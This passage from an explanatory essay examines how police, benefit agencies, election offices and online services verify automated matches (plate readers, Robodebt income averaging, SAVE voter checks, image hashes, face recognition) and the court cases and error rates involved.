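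San Francisco trained its officers to verify an alert in two steps, first by reading the plate themselves and then by checking that the number was still wanted. The officers in the camera car had a suspect in custody and couldn't stop Green. Their photograph was too blurred to read, and they never got a clear view of her plate. One of them, Officer Esparza, radioed a dispatcher to check the number. The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and added that it belonged to a gray GMC truck.

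Sergeant Kim, who was nearby, heard all this and then saw the Lexus. He noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched, but he didn't read the rest. Reading only part of a plate is a poor way to catch a misread, because the software usually gets most of the characters right, as it did with six of Green's seven. Kim followed Green while he waited for other officers, and at one point sat behind her at a red light with nothing blocking his view of the plate.

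At least four officers then pointed guns at Green. Kim handcuffed her while she knelt, and officers searched her and the car before Kim ran the full plate number. By her account, the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. Kim admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate.

A trial judge ruled for the city without a jury, finding that Kim had reasonably but mistakenly assumed that Esparza had checked the plate. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Both sides accepted that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself give police reasonable suspicion, the level of evidence they need for a brief stop. The court left a jury to decide whether Kim had reasonable suspicion, whether the stop amounted to an arrest without probable cause, and whether the officers used excessive force. It also refused, at that stage, to give Kim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages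 unless they violate clearly established rights.

San Francisco had no policy on whether the camera crew or the officer making the stop should read the plate. The court added that Kim could reasonably have relied on Esparza if Esparza had looked at the plate and misread it, but Esparza had neither looked nor said that he had.

Verifying the plate doesn't settle how officers may treat the driver. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit cited Green's case as clearly establishing that officers can be liable for making a high-risk stop on reasonable suspicion alone. A high-risk stop typically involves several officers, drawn guns and handcuffs. It also takes time to arrange, as Kim's wait for backup did, so officers often have time to read the plate before the stops that can do the most harm.

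### A Colorado car and a Montana motorcycle

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam and her sister, daughter and nieces. Officers ordered them to the ground at gunpoint, handcuffed some of the children, and kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes. According to PBS, the police system had flagged Gilliam's Dodge as stolen, but the stolen vehicle was a Montana motorcycle with the same plate number. A lawsuit over the stop ended in a $1.9 million settlement, CBS News reported.

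The Institute for Justice lists this case as a misread plate, but PBS and CBS News report that the two plates had the same number. Reading Gilliam's plate character by character would therefore only have confirmed the match. To catch the error, an officer had to notice that the states differed or that the record described a motorcycle.

Police have some reason to be suspicious when a vehicle doesn't match its record, because thieves move plates between cars. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) counted, in two months of 2025, 24 stolen plates on vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. San Francisco made a similar argument about the GMC truck in Green's case. That argument doesn't apply to Aurora, because a Colorado plate can't be the stolen Montana plate, whatever vehicle it is on.

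### How often the software misreads plates

The Roseville Police Department in California has published one of the few measured misread rates. Of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024, 1,011 (71%) were misreads, with causes such as blurred pictures and characters that look alike (Carscoops, 2026). One innocent driver set off alerts repeatedly because the software read a 9 as an 8.

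This is the share of alerts that were wrong, which can be far higher than the share of plates that the software misreads. Flock Safety, the leading supplier of plate readers in the US and the maker of Roseville's, claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. Both figures could be right, because very few passing cars are on a hot list. Suppose that a million cars pass, that 30 of them are listed, and that the software misreads 7% of all plates. It will correctly flag about 28 of the listed cars. If one in 1,000 of its 70,000 misreadings happens to be a listed number, it will also flag 70 cars that aren't on the list, and 71% of its alerts will be wrong. (The 30 and the one in 1,000 are invented.)

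Roseville reports that none of its misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the picture with the listed number and asks the originating agency whether the plate is still wanted. An officer who finds the car must then read the number aloud from the physical plate to the dispatcher, which makes it hard to check only the first three characters. These are the department's own figures, but they suggest that people can catch misreads very reliably when someone is assigned to check for them. Because Roseville contacts the other agency before the stop, it accepts that some stolen cars will get away in the meantime.

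Some police departments still miss plate-reading errors. On 11 February 2026 an officer in Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped a couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread their plate. Carscoops reported that police handcuffed both adults before anyone noticed the error, while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. In an earlier case in Española, New Mexico, police handcuffed a 12-year-old after a camera read the final 2 on her sister's plate as a 7, according to a lawsuit described by CBS News.

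By July 2026, the Institute for Justice had identified at least 27 wrongful stops, detentions and arrests since 2018. Officers drew guns in nearly two-thirds of them. Machine errors caused about a third of all the cases, and human errors caused the rest. The cases come from news reports and court records, so the count probably leaves out many stops that ended quietly with an apology. Some of the human errors did not involve hot lists. For example, San Diego police searched camera records for a red Alfa Romeo and arrested the people in a different one.

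### When the plate is right and the record is wrong

Officers can't tell from the plate that a record is out of date. Between August and September 2025, officers in Los Angeles confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches and then learned that the vehicles weren't stolen. Another 337 alerts in that period led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle, so nearly a third of these 498 alerts were for cars that weren't stolen. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General warns that the data are incomplete, partly because the software records "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats all 161 as traffic stops, but the Inspector General's report doesn't give the number of drivers stopped.

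Figures from Oak Park, Illinois, are similar. According to the Institute for Justice, in a typical reporting period police there released the driver because of data problems in at least a third of the stops prompted by Flock alerts.

Los Angeles police blamed delays by other forces, or by owners, in clearing plates from the lists. They have a point, because only the agency that entered an NCIC vehicle record can cancel or clear it. If another force recovers the car, it can mark the record as located, and NCIC retires the record ten days later. But if the owner finds the car and tells nobody, the record stays. Hire cars seem prone to this problem. In 2018 police in Hercules, California, held two brothers at gunpoint over a hire car that was still on a hot list after its recovery, and in 2022 police in Greenville, South Carolina, detained two women for the same reason.

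Agencies must review their NCIC records from time to time, but a state can choose to have stolen-vehicle and plate records reviewed only once, when they are 60 to 90 days old. Some agencies set entries to expire automatically. Plates that Los Angeles police add to their own list by hand expire after three days, and Roseville's expire after 30. The Los Angeles County sheriff's entries do not expire automatically. A short limit removes old records without anyone having to remember them, but it drops cars that are still missing unless someone enters them again.

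Police and journalists often describe a bad record as a camera error. When police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded the car reviewer Joel Feder in 2026, FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* blamed the plate reader. 404 Media reported that a police department in California had entered the plate of Feder's test car as stolen. If so, the camera may have read the plate correctly, and the officers needed to confirm the record with the California department rather than recheck the plate.

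Officers can also check the vehicle identification number, but this requires a usable record of the car. In Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), the motoring journalist Tim Esterdahl describes being stopped in Nebraska in a Range Rover on loan from its maker. The plate reader had matched the wrong vehicle, and the police database couldn't verify the manufacturer-owned car's identification number. Sorting this out took an hour and a half.

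Letting a wrongly stopped driver go doesn't correct the hot list that led to the stop. In three Colorado cases from 2025 and 2026, officers mistakenly put an innocent driver's plate on a Flock hot list, and police pulled each driver over repeatedly.

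## Data matching in benefits and voter rolls

When a benefit or election office acts on a wrong match, the person affected usually learns of it from a letter, sometimes after the payment has stopped or the registration has been cancelled, whereas a driver whom police stop by mistake finds out within minutes. Most of these benefit and voter matches are exact, so rereading the two records seldom exposes an error. Checking a match means finding out what the records mean, and in several large programmes officials left that to the recipient of the letter.

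### Verifying a match before cutting a payment

In the US, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many of the programmes in which federal agencies compare their records by computer with those of other agencies or states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, an agency must verify the information from a match before it suspends, reduces, ends or denies a payment under a federal benefit programme, or takes other adverse action against someone. It must also notify people that it uses their information this way and let them contest the accuracy of that information.

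Suppose a match indicates that a man on housing assistance earns wages at a warehouse 300 miles away. Both files contain his Social Security number, so a clerk who compared them would confirm the match. But another man may have used the number to get the job. To verify the match independently, an official has to look outside the two files, for example by asking the warehouse for a copy of the worker's identity card. Notifying the man on housing assistance also matters, because he may be able to clear up the mistake in one phone call.

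The Act has many exceptions, including matches of tax information for tax administration, matches to intercept certain tax refunds, and matches to gather evidence against a named person once an investigation has begun. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies disagreed about which matches the Act covers. It attributed this partly to unclear guidance from the White House budget office.

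This uncertainty became more important in 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected SAVE, its system for checking immigration status and citizenship, to Social Security records. Sauer (2026), the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, says in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that federal agencies have since sent SAVE more than 298 million requests. The League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued to stop the new system. In June 2026 a federal judge, Sooknanan (2026), ruled in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* that the system broke other privacy laws, so she did not decide the claims under the 1988 Act. She noted, however, that nothing in the Act authorises a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems. In September the Supreme Court let the system run again while the case continues,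 so it is operating without a ruling on whether it complies with the Act.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency skips verification. The Department of Human Services proposed the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The department compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with their income in tax office data.

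Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, while the tax data gave totals for much longer periods, often a whole year. The department worked around this by income averaging, dividing each total evenly among the fortnights it covered.

Consider a woman who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Suppose that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (These rates are invented and simpler than the real ones.)

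| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |

She reported her earnings correctly and received the correct benefit. Averaging assigns half of her wages to the months when she earned nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and receives a demand for A$5,850.

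Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who move on and off benefits usually don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

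Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of records gave an officer a reason to investigate, and the officer could ask the employer for payroll records. Robodebt removed most of that work. The department instead asked recipients to explain the mismatch, and if they didn't reply or couldn't produce the evidence, it generally used the average. Some recipients needed payslips that were five or more years old, from employers that had since closed.

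Putting an officer back in the process would have helped only if the officer had to ask when the person earned the money. In the example, the name, the tax total and the division are all correct, so an officer who checked only those would have approved the debt.

The Royal Commission found that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. It collected more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people (The New Daily (2023)). A settlement in 2020 was worth A$1.2 billion, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

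People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. Each decision dealt with one person's debt and left the method in place. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

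### Two voters with one name and one birthday

Election offices match records to find voters who have died, moved away or registered twice. In the Interstate Crosscheck Program, led by Kris Kobach when he was Kansas's secretary of state, states uploaded their voter files and looked for people who appeared in more than one.

A shared name and date of birth is weak evidence that two voting records belong to the same person. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) found more than 2.8 million pairs of records from the 2012 presidential election with the same first name, last name and date of birth. It estimated that about 30,000 of these pairs were one person recorded as voting twice (ProPublica), so about 99 in 100 pairs were two different people.

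So many coincidences are plausible because the roughly 130 million people who voted in 2012 form more than eight quadrillion pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 55 years, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people with the same name, some 420 billion of the pairs share a birth date. Only one in 150,000 of those pairs needs to share a first name and surname too to produce 2.8 million matches. Unlike Fellegi and Sunter's rule, exact matching also ignores how rare a name is.

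Even the figure of 30,000, or about one voter in 4,000, is probably too high. Poll workers sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. Based on an audit, Goel and colleagues suggest that such errors could account for some of the apparent double votes.

They also tested one suggested remedy, cancelling the older registration whenever two had the same name and birth date. Using data from states that shared Social Security numbers, which help show whether two records belong to one person, they estimated that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented. The rule would cancel the registrations of some people who merely shared a name and birth date with another voter. It could also harm a voter who had two registrations but used only the older one, so a state that confirms both records belong to one person still can't be sure it is safe to cancel one of them.

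### How SAVE checks a voter roll

The government created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Until 2025, users had to enter a DHS number, such as an alien registration number, and could look up only one person at a time. Election offices often don't know these numbers, and most US-born citizens don't have one. In May 2025, after an executive order by President Trump, DHS let users search by Social Security number and upload whole lists.

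An election office now fills in a spreadsheet with voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. Software looks for each voter in the Social Security Administration's master file. If the file lists the person as a citizen, the check ends. If it doesn't, and a DHS number is available, the software searches 16 more government systems. If those don't confirm citizenship either, an analyst reviews the case and may look up paper records.

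That is a serious confirmation stage, but some voters never reach it. According to Sooknanan, when there is no DHS number, the automated search ends and the election office receives a request for more information. The office probably doesn't have the number, so it has to write to the voter.

SAVE's main weakness is that Social Security records can be out of date. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and they don't have to report the change until they want a new card or claim a benefit. SAVE can therefore find the right person and still return the wrong status. DHS's internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025 warned that inaccurate data "could cause incomplete or false results".

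### Citizens on the lists

Texas ran all 18 million of its registered voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. Counties gave these people 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed those who didn't respond. The state later reinstated about 20% of the 2,724 after finding that they were citizens, and referred 117 cases for investigation of possible illegal voting, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The 20% is a minimum because it excludes any citizens who lost their registration and haven't noticed or complained.

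Election offices could have caught some of these errors from their own files. In Travis County, which includes Austin, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship (The Washington Times, 2026). ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026), an investigation with The Texas Tribune, reports that Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, pulled the registration forms of 74 flagged voters after receiving a list of them. The second form had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony. More than half of the 74 turned out to be citizens.

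Missouri told its counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before the state had tried to confirm the results. ProPublica found that SAVE was wrong about hundreds of those voters. DHS has had to correct information it gave to at least five states.

### What officials must do before removing a voter

DHS's standard agreement with states requires them to seek additional verification for any voter whom SAVE doesn't confirm as a citizen, and to contact the voter for proof. Before removing anyone from the roll, a state must provide notice and a hearing, or whatever other due process the law requires.

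Federal law also bars states from "systematically" removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, although they may still look into individual cases. When the Supreme Court revived SAVE on 25 September 2026, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, the majority relied on SAVE's usefulness for these individual inquiries. Courts disagree on whether the 90-day rule protects noncitizens who should never have been on the roll. The Supreme Court will hear a case on that question on 8 December, according to Freedom Bunker's *One Noncitizen Voted 16 Times* (2026).

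These rules leave states considerable room to treat silence as confirmation, as Texas did. Silence is poor evidence because an election office can't tell whether someone who didn't reply is a citizen without checking another record. A citizen may have moved, taken the letter for a scam or been unable to find a birth certificate in 30 days, while a noncitizen may not reply for fear of prosecution.

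States differ in how they treat flagged voters while they wait. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that Utah sent ballots with only the federal races to more than 4,000 flagged voters who hadn't responded. Alaska wrote to more than 3,000 voters and marked them inactive, then restored hundreds. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 people two days before early voting began, but its election board confirmed that citizens could vote while it resolved the queries. This approach does the least damage if a match is wrong, though Human Rights Watch worries that the letters may have discouraged some people from voting.

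### Totals announced before review

The federal government has also produced its own lists, separately from SAVE, by comparing voter rolls with immigration records. In July 2026 Trump announced that his administration had found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states. DHS said close to 16,000 of them were in Nevada.

NPR's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026) reports that in a call with Nevada officials the next month, a DHS official called that figure "the ceiling" and acknowledged that staff still had to review each voter manually. A day later, DHS sent the state 185 voter numbers that it was confident belonged to noncitizens, about 1% of the total it had announced. More than 14,000 others needed additional review. DHS had announced unconfirmed matches as if it had already confirmed them, though some of those voters may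 well be noncitizens. It also refused to give Nevada the data behind the 185 matches, so the state couldn't check them.

In October the Justice Department went further and demanded that California set aside the ballots of 20,930 "likely" noncitizens. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, could not find 8,880 of these people (42%) on the state's current voter file, and at least 22 people on the list appeared to be citizens (Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026)). The missing names suggest careless matching, as do some birth dates in the Santa Cruz County list that were in the future. The 42% figure doesn't show how many citizens were wrongly listed, since noncitizens can also be missing from the file.

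The courts refused to make California set the ballots aside. The night before the election, a federal judge in Washington ruled in another case that the two departments had no authority to give election officials such lists, according to Joffe-Block (2026), in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue*. The government could still appeal.

### The case for SAVE

Sauer defends SAVE by noting that since May 2025 it has verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300. The old system couldn't confirm most US-born citizens, and neither court that ruled against the new one found that the update had made it less accurate. This is a good argument for using Social Security records. However, bulk searches also changed who gets checked. An outdated record that might once have delayed a single application can now prompt a letter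 to someone who has voted for years without trouble.

He also argues that SAVE only reports to states whether the federal government can confirm a person's citizenship, never that someone is not a citizen. On this view, the state is responsible for any wrongful removal. States do make the final decision, and Texas could have checked its counties' files before it demanded proof. But according to Sooknanan, SAVE can return "Lawful Permanent Resident", which a clerk would reasonably take to mean that the voter isn't a citizen.

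Sauer points out that the plaintiffs identified only four affected voters, all in Texas, among tens of millions of checks. Those four are the ones who gave sworn statements for the lawsuit. Texas's own figures imply that it reinstated around 540 citizens.

The defenders' claim that some noncitizens register and vote is better supported. Lucas (2026), in *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens*, counts at least seven states that found noncitizens on their rolls in the first half of 2026. Freedom Bunker cites county records of a noncitizen in Yavapai County, Arizona, who has voted 16 times since 1990, and of four in Brazos County, Texas, who each voted in three elections. Such cases are rare, but an election office that ignored every SAVE result would probably miss some of them.

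Some of these people did not intend to break the law. In New Jersey, a software error at the motor vehicle agency registered roughly 6,600 people who had said they weren't citizens, and fewer than 400 of them voted. Election officials elsewhere found that county staff had added some noncitizens by mistake, and that others had ticked the box to register on the same form where they said they weren't citizens (*Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026)). A clerk who pulls the registration form, as Lennon did, can therefore confirm some of SAVE's matches and reject others without first writing to the voter.

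## File fingerprints and whether anyone has looked at the file

When an online service in the US matches a user's file with a known image of child sexual abuse, it can report the user before anyone has opened the file. The match is already linked to the user's account details, whereas a DNA laboratory usually learns the name only after people have confirmed the match. In January 2021, Facebook reported Aaron Holmes's account for two images that none of its staff had viewed. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Holmes* (2024), the report included his email address, date of birth, profile photo and internet address, and the same details for the person who received the images.

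Services skip viewing a matched file because someone has normally already looked at another copy of the same picture. Whether that earlier review is enough depends on how the software matched the two copies and whether the first person judged the picture correctly.

### Identical files, similar pictures and new ones

Exact file matching relies on cryptographic hashes, which are codes computed from all the data in a file. MD5, a common kind, produces a 32-character code for any file. Changing a single pixel in an image changes its code, so the method finds only identical copies. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible MD5 codes, so two different files will almost never share one by accident.

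Courts often cite error rates much higher than MD5's as proof that hashes are reliable. In *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit lists rates of less than one in a billion, one in 50 billion and one in nine quintillion as if they were equivalent. A service that checked a billion uploads against ten million known hashes would make 10 quadrillion comparisons. An error rate of one in 50 billion would produce 200,000 false matches, while MD5 should produce none.

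Perceptual hashes are codes that reflect how a picture looks. Software matches any two codes within a set distance of each other, so it can also find copies that someone has resized or compressed. As with face scores, the threshold can be too loose. If each code is a string of 64 ones and zeros and the software tolerates eight differences (illustrative numbers), about 5.1 billion codes would match any given code. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random, a chance match would be 5.1 billion times as likely as under an exact rule, but would still occur in only one pair in 3.6 billion. But real pictures aren't random, and two different photographs with a similar layout can have similar codes.

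A classifier uses patterns it learned in training to estimate whether a new picture shows abuse, rather than comparing the picture with a known one. It can find images that nobody has reported before, but it can also flag an innocent photograph of a naked child, and in that case there is no earlier human judgement to rely on. According to the Eleventh Circuit, a Google employee reviews a suspicious file if its hash isn't on the company's list.

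### From the upload to the detective

Federal law doesn't require companies to search for these images, but a company that knows of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020.

In *United States v. Johnson* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Google's video-matching software flagged files in Stephen Johnson's online storage in October 2020. Google sent NCMEC 19 reports, in which it listed about 220 files and noted that nobody at Google had viewed them. NCMEC's computers ran automatic checks and forwarded everything to a police task force in Virginia, which referred the case to Washington. In December, Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of the videos and confirmed what they were. As far as the court's account shows, he was the first person after Johnson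 to look at them.

Other companies have had a person view files before reporting them. Yahoo's policy was to do this for every file, and employees of the messaging service Kik viewed each image in a separate report about Holmes. Google does so only some of the time. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google's software matched 156 files in one account, and a reviewer opened 31 of them. An NCMEC employee then opened the same 31, so the other 125 files reached the police without anyone having seen them.

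Confirming the file doesn't identify the person who uploaded it. The matches in the Lowers report were correct, but the NCMEC employee believed that the internet address was in Bedford County, Virginia. The sheriff's office there left the report for almost six months before finding that the address belonged to a home in Chesapeake. Chesapeake police searched the home, where a couple lived with two children, and took ten devices but found nothing illegal. The couple's adult son, Nico Lowers, had moved to North Carolina and later confessed.

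### The label behind the hash

A hash on a list means only that somebody once decided the picture belonged there. Facebook's software matched one of Holmes's images with an entry on an NCMEC list, and the company put the image in the industry's category for a young child in a sex act. The match may well have been perfect, but the Ninth Circuit noted that neither of the two images met the federal definition of child pornography. Police later found hundreds of other images on Holmes's phone, but another person with a copy of that picture may have no others.

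A wrong label does more damage than a chance match, which affects only one upload, because a mislabelled picture produces a match for everybody who has a copy. Comparing the hashes again will only confirm the match. If the comparison never fails but one label in 100 is wrong, about one matched file in 100 will be mislabelled, or more if the mislabelled pictures are popular. The Fourth Circuit found no evidence in Lowers's case of how often Google's reviewers label pictures correctly.

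Rechecking a label is also difficult because Google's list holds the hash and not the picture. Police sometimes have their own copy of the file to check. In a Ninth Circuit case from May 2026, agents tried and failed to download files that a man named Johnsen was offering to share. According to the opinion on FindLaw, they matched the hashes of nine files to known files in law enforcement's library and viewed the library copies instead. This lets an officer check the label without opening anyone's private file, though the check is only as reliable as the match between the two copies. The court accepted the matches as support for a search warrant. As Devin's Digest (2026) explains, a warrant requires only a "fair probability" of finding evidence, and the names of Johnsen's files also supported the warrant.

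### Opening the file without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant for a search, applies to the government, not to private companies. If a private party has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go beyond it.

Two Supreme Court cases mark the limits of what agents can examine without a warrant after private parties have opened a package. In *Walter* (1980), a shipment of films went to the wrong address, and the people who opened it read the descriptions on the boxes but couldn't make out what was on the films. FBI agents who then projected the films needed a warrant. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx workers opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. An agent who looked inside again didn't need a warrant, because it was virtually certain that the parcel held nothing else of significance.

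A matched file that nobody at the company has opened falls somewhere between the two. The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *Miller* (2020) treated it like the parcel, and the Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026. The Ninth Circuit treated it like the films in *Wilson* (2021), as did the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth Circuit in its March 2026 decision on Lowers.

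The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that the computer had merely saved one person the trouble of confirming what another had already concluded. It rejected the comparison with film boxes, because a person writes a label to describe the contents, whereas software computes a hash from the contents themselves. For exact hashes this is persuasive. An officer who opens the file will see a picture that a Google employee has already seen, and that remains true even if the employee labelled it wrongly. (The FedEx workers didn't know that the powder was cocaine, either.)

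The Fourth Circuit answered that the employee had seen the picture in a stranger's account. Lowers could not have objected to a search of the stranger's files, so Google's review of them could not reduce his privacy in his own. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an exact match shows that Lowers has the same picture, whoever's copy the employee saw. The court's better argument is that Google's software had produced only a string of characters for each file, and the detective learned much more by opening three of the files. She also risked opening something private and legal if the software or the original reviewer had made a mistake.

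Much of this disagreement comes from different evidence about Google's software. In Brillhart's case, an investigator testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody contradicted her. In Lowers's case, the government gave up its chance for a hearing and offered no evidence of accuracy, while a Google employee said in an affidavit that the system finds "exact or very similar" images. Google may use different hashes for different purposes. If so, a ruling about its exact hashes doesn't cover all its matches.

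In Johnson's case, the D.C. Circuit couldn't tell whether any of his files were identical to files that a reviewer had seen, because Google's video software also flags slightly modified videos and videos that contain only part of a known one. The judges knew of no court that had extended the private-search rule to an inexact match, and they left the question open.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had arguably done so six months earlier, in *State v. Gasper*. Snapchat had matched a 16-second video using PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash. According to Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?*, the court held that the match made officers virtually certain of what the video contained. The opinion on FindLaw shows that the only witness at the hearing, a sheriff's detective, testified that PhotoDNA was reliable in his experience. His testimony is some evidence of reliability,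 but one officer's caseload can't establish an error rate. Justice Crawford objected that the decision let police use a company's software to justify going further than the company had, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

Some judges would decide these cases on the provider's terms of service, without discussing hashes. Judge Randolph, writing separately in Johnson's case, argued that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy because Google had told him it might scan his files and would report what it found. The Seventh Circuit took a similar view of terms of service in May 2026, in a case against Adam Blocker. The Fourth Circuit disagrees. It compared Lowers to a hotel guest, who knows that housekeeping has a key but doesn't expect the police to walk in.

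The Supreme Court may have to settle this. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Blocker v. United States*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) argue that the Seventh Circuit's view is untenable after *Chatrie*. In that June 2026 ruling, the justices held that people don't give up their privacy in phone location data just by using a phone in ordinary ways. Gasper has petitioned too, and the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists his case for the justices' conference on 28 September.

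So far, defendants have seldom gained much from winning the argument about warrants. Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reported that the Second Circuit ruled that police should not have opened Maher's file but still refused to exclude the evidence. Lowers's conviction stood because police found the decisive evidence months later by other means. The Ninth Circuit, however, ruled in Holmes's favour on the evidence from his phone and his statements to police, partly because no binding precedent had clearly allowed the agent to open the images.

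Requiring a warrant probably wouldn't burden the police much. Sullivan eventually applied for one, and his application established probable cause without describing anything he had seen in the videos. The magistrate refused to sign it only because he thought Sullivan didn't need it. There is usually no rush either, since the company has already sent the police a copy. But a judge deciding on such a warrant sees only the match and its label, so although the warrant restrains the police, someone still has to open the file to find out whether the label is right.

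### Looking before reporting

In 2021 Apple proposed a system in which an iPhone would use a perceptual hash to compare photos with known abuse images as the owner uploaded them to Apple's storage service. Apple could not have viewed the matched photos until the account reached a set number of matches. Apple's own staff would then have examined the photos and reported the account to NCMEC only if they confirmed the matches.

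Requiring several matches removes most false alarms before a person sees anything. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million, that each user has 10,000 photos, and that the errors are independent. Among a million users, about 10,000 would have at least one false match, but only about 50 would have two or more. About one user in six million would have three or more.

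A threshold of three might be too low if the error rate turned out to be worse than the tests suggested. At one false match per 10,000 photos, about 8% of these users would have three or more false matches, while practically none would have 30. A high threshold therefore protects users even if the company has badly underestimated its error rate. However, a reviewer would never check someone who stores only a few known abuse images.

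The weak point is again the assumption that matches are independent, as it was with the twins whose records a scoring rule would merge. If a parent takes 40 nearly identical photos of one scene, a single resemblance could produce many false matches, so Apple would still have needed the reviewer. Critics worried more that governments would make Apple search for other kinds of pictures, and the company abandoned the plan.

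Classifiers make review harder, because the reviewer has no known image for comparison. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. Google closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. A reviewer who sees only such a photograph can tell that it shows a naked child, but someone has to ask the father or the doctor to learn why it was taken.

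## How often reviewers catch a wrong face match

A reviewer checking a face match usually has both photographs on the screen and can judge whether they show the same person without contacting anyone else. Many people lack the skill to do this well. Most recognise a friend easily but find it much harder to compare two pictures of a stranger. The average person gets 10–30% of such comparisons wrong, depending on the test, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024). Individual accuracy ranges from little better than guessing to almost perfect.

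### Eight faces from the passport files

Australia's passport office searches its existing photographs for the face of each new applicant, in case that person already holds a passport in another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this search in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each applicant, software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar strangers. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with the applicant's own previous passport photograph, which for adults was nearly ten years old on average. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the list didn't include them.

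Thirty-six students gave the right answer on 45.1% of the lists for adults and 39.0% of those for children. In a second experiment, which allowed 18 seconds per list, 24 passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work scored 48.1%, and 48 untrained people scored 47.6%. Individual passport staff scored between 20% and 85%, but officers with long service did no better than newcomers.

Someone who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%, because half the lists didn't contain the applicant, but would have caught no fraud. So the officers' picks had some value. But wrong picks were common, and an office that acted on them without further checks would have accused many honest applicants.

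In an older experiment, people chose among ten photographs taken within minutes of the search image and got about 30% wrong. Ageing explains part of the difference, since people are harder to recognise in ten-year-old pictures, but not the errors on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the size of the database, which let the software find closer lookalikes than a researcher could by hand. Participants also did slightly worse when the applicant was white (48.1% correct, against 52.3% for other applicants). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have had more lookalikes to choose from for white applicants.

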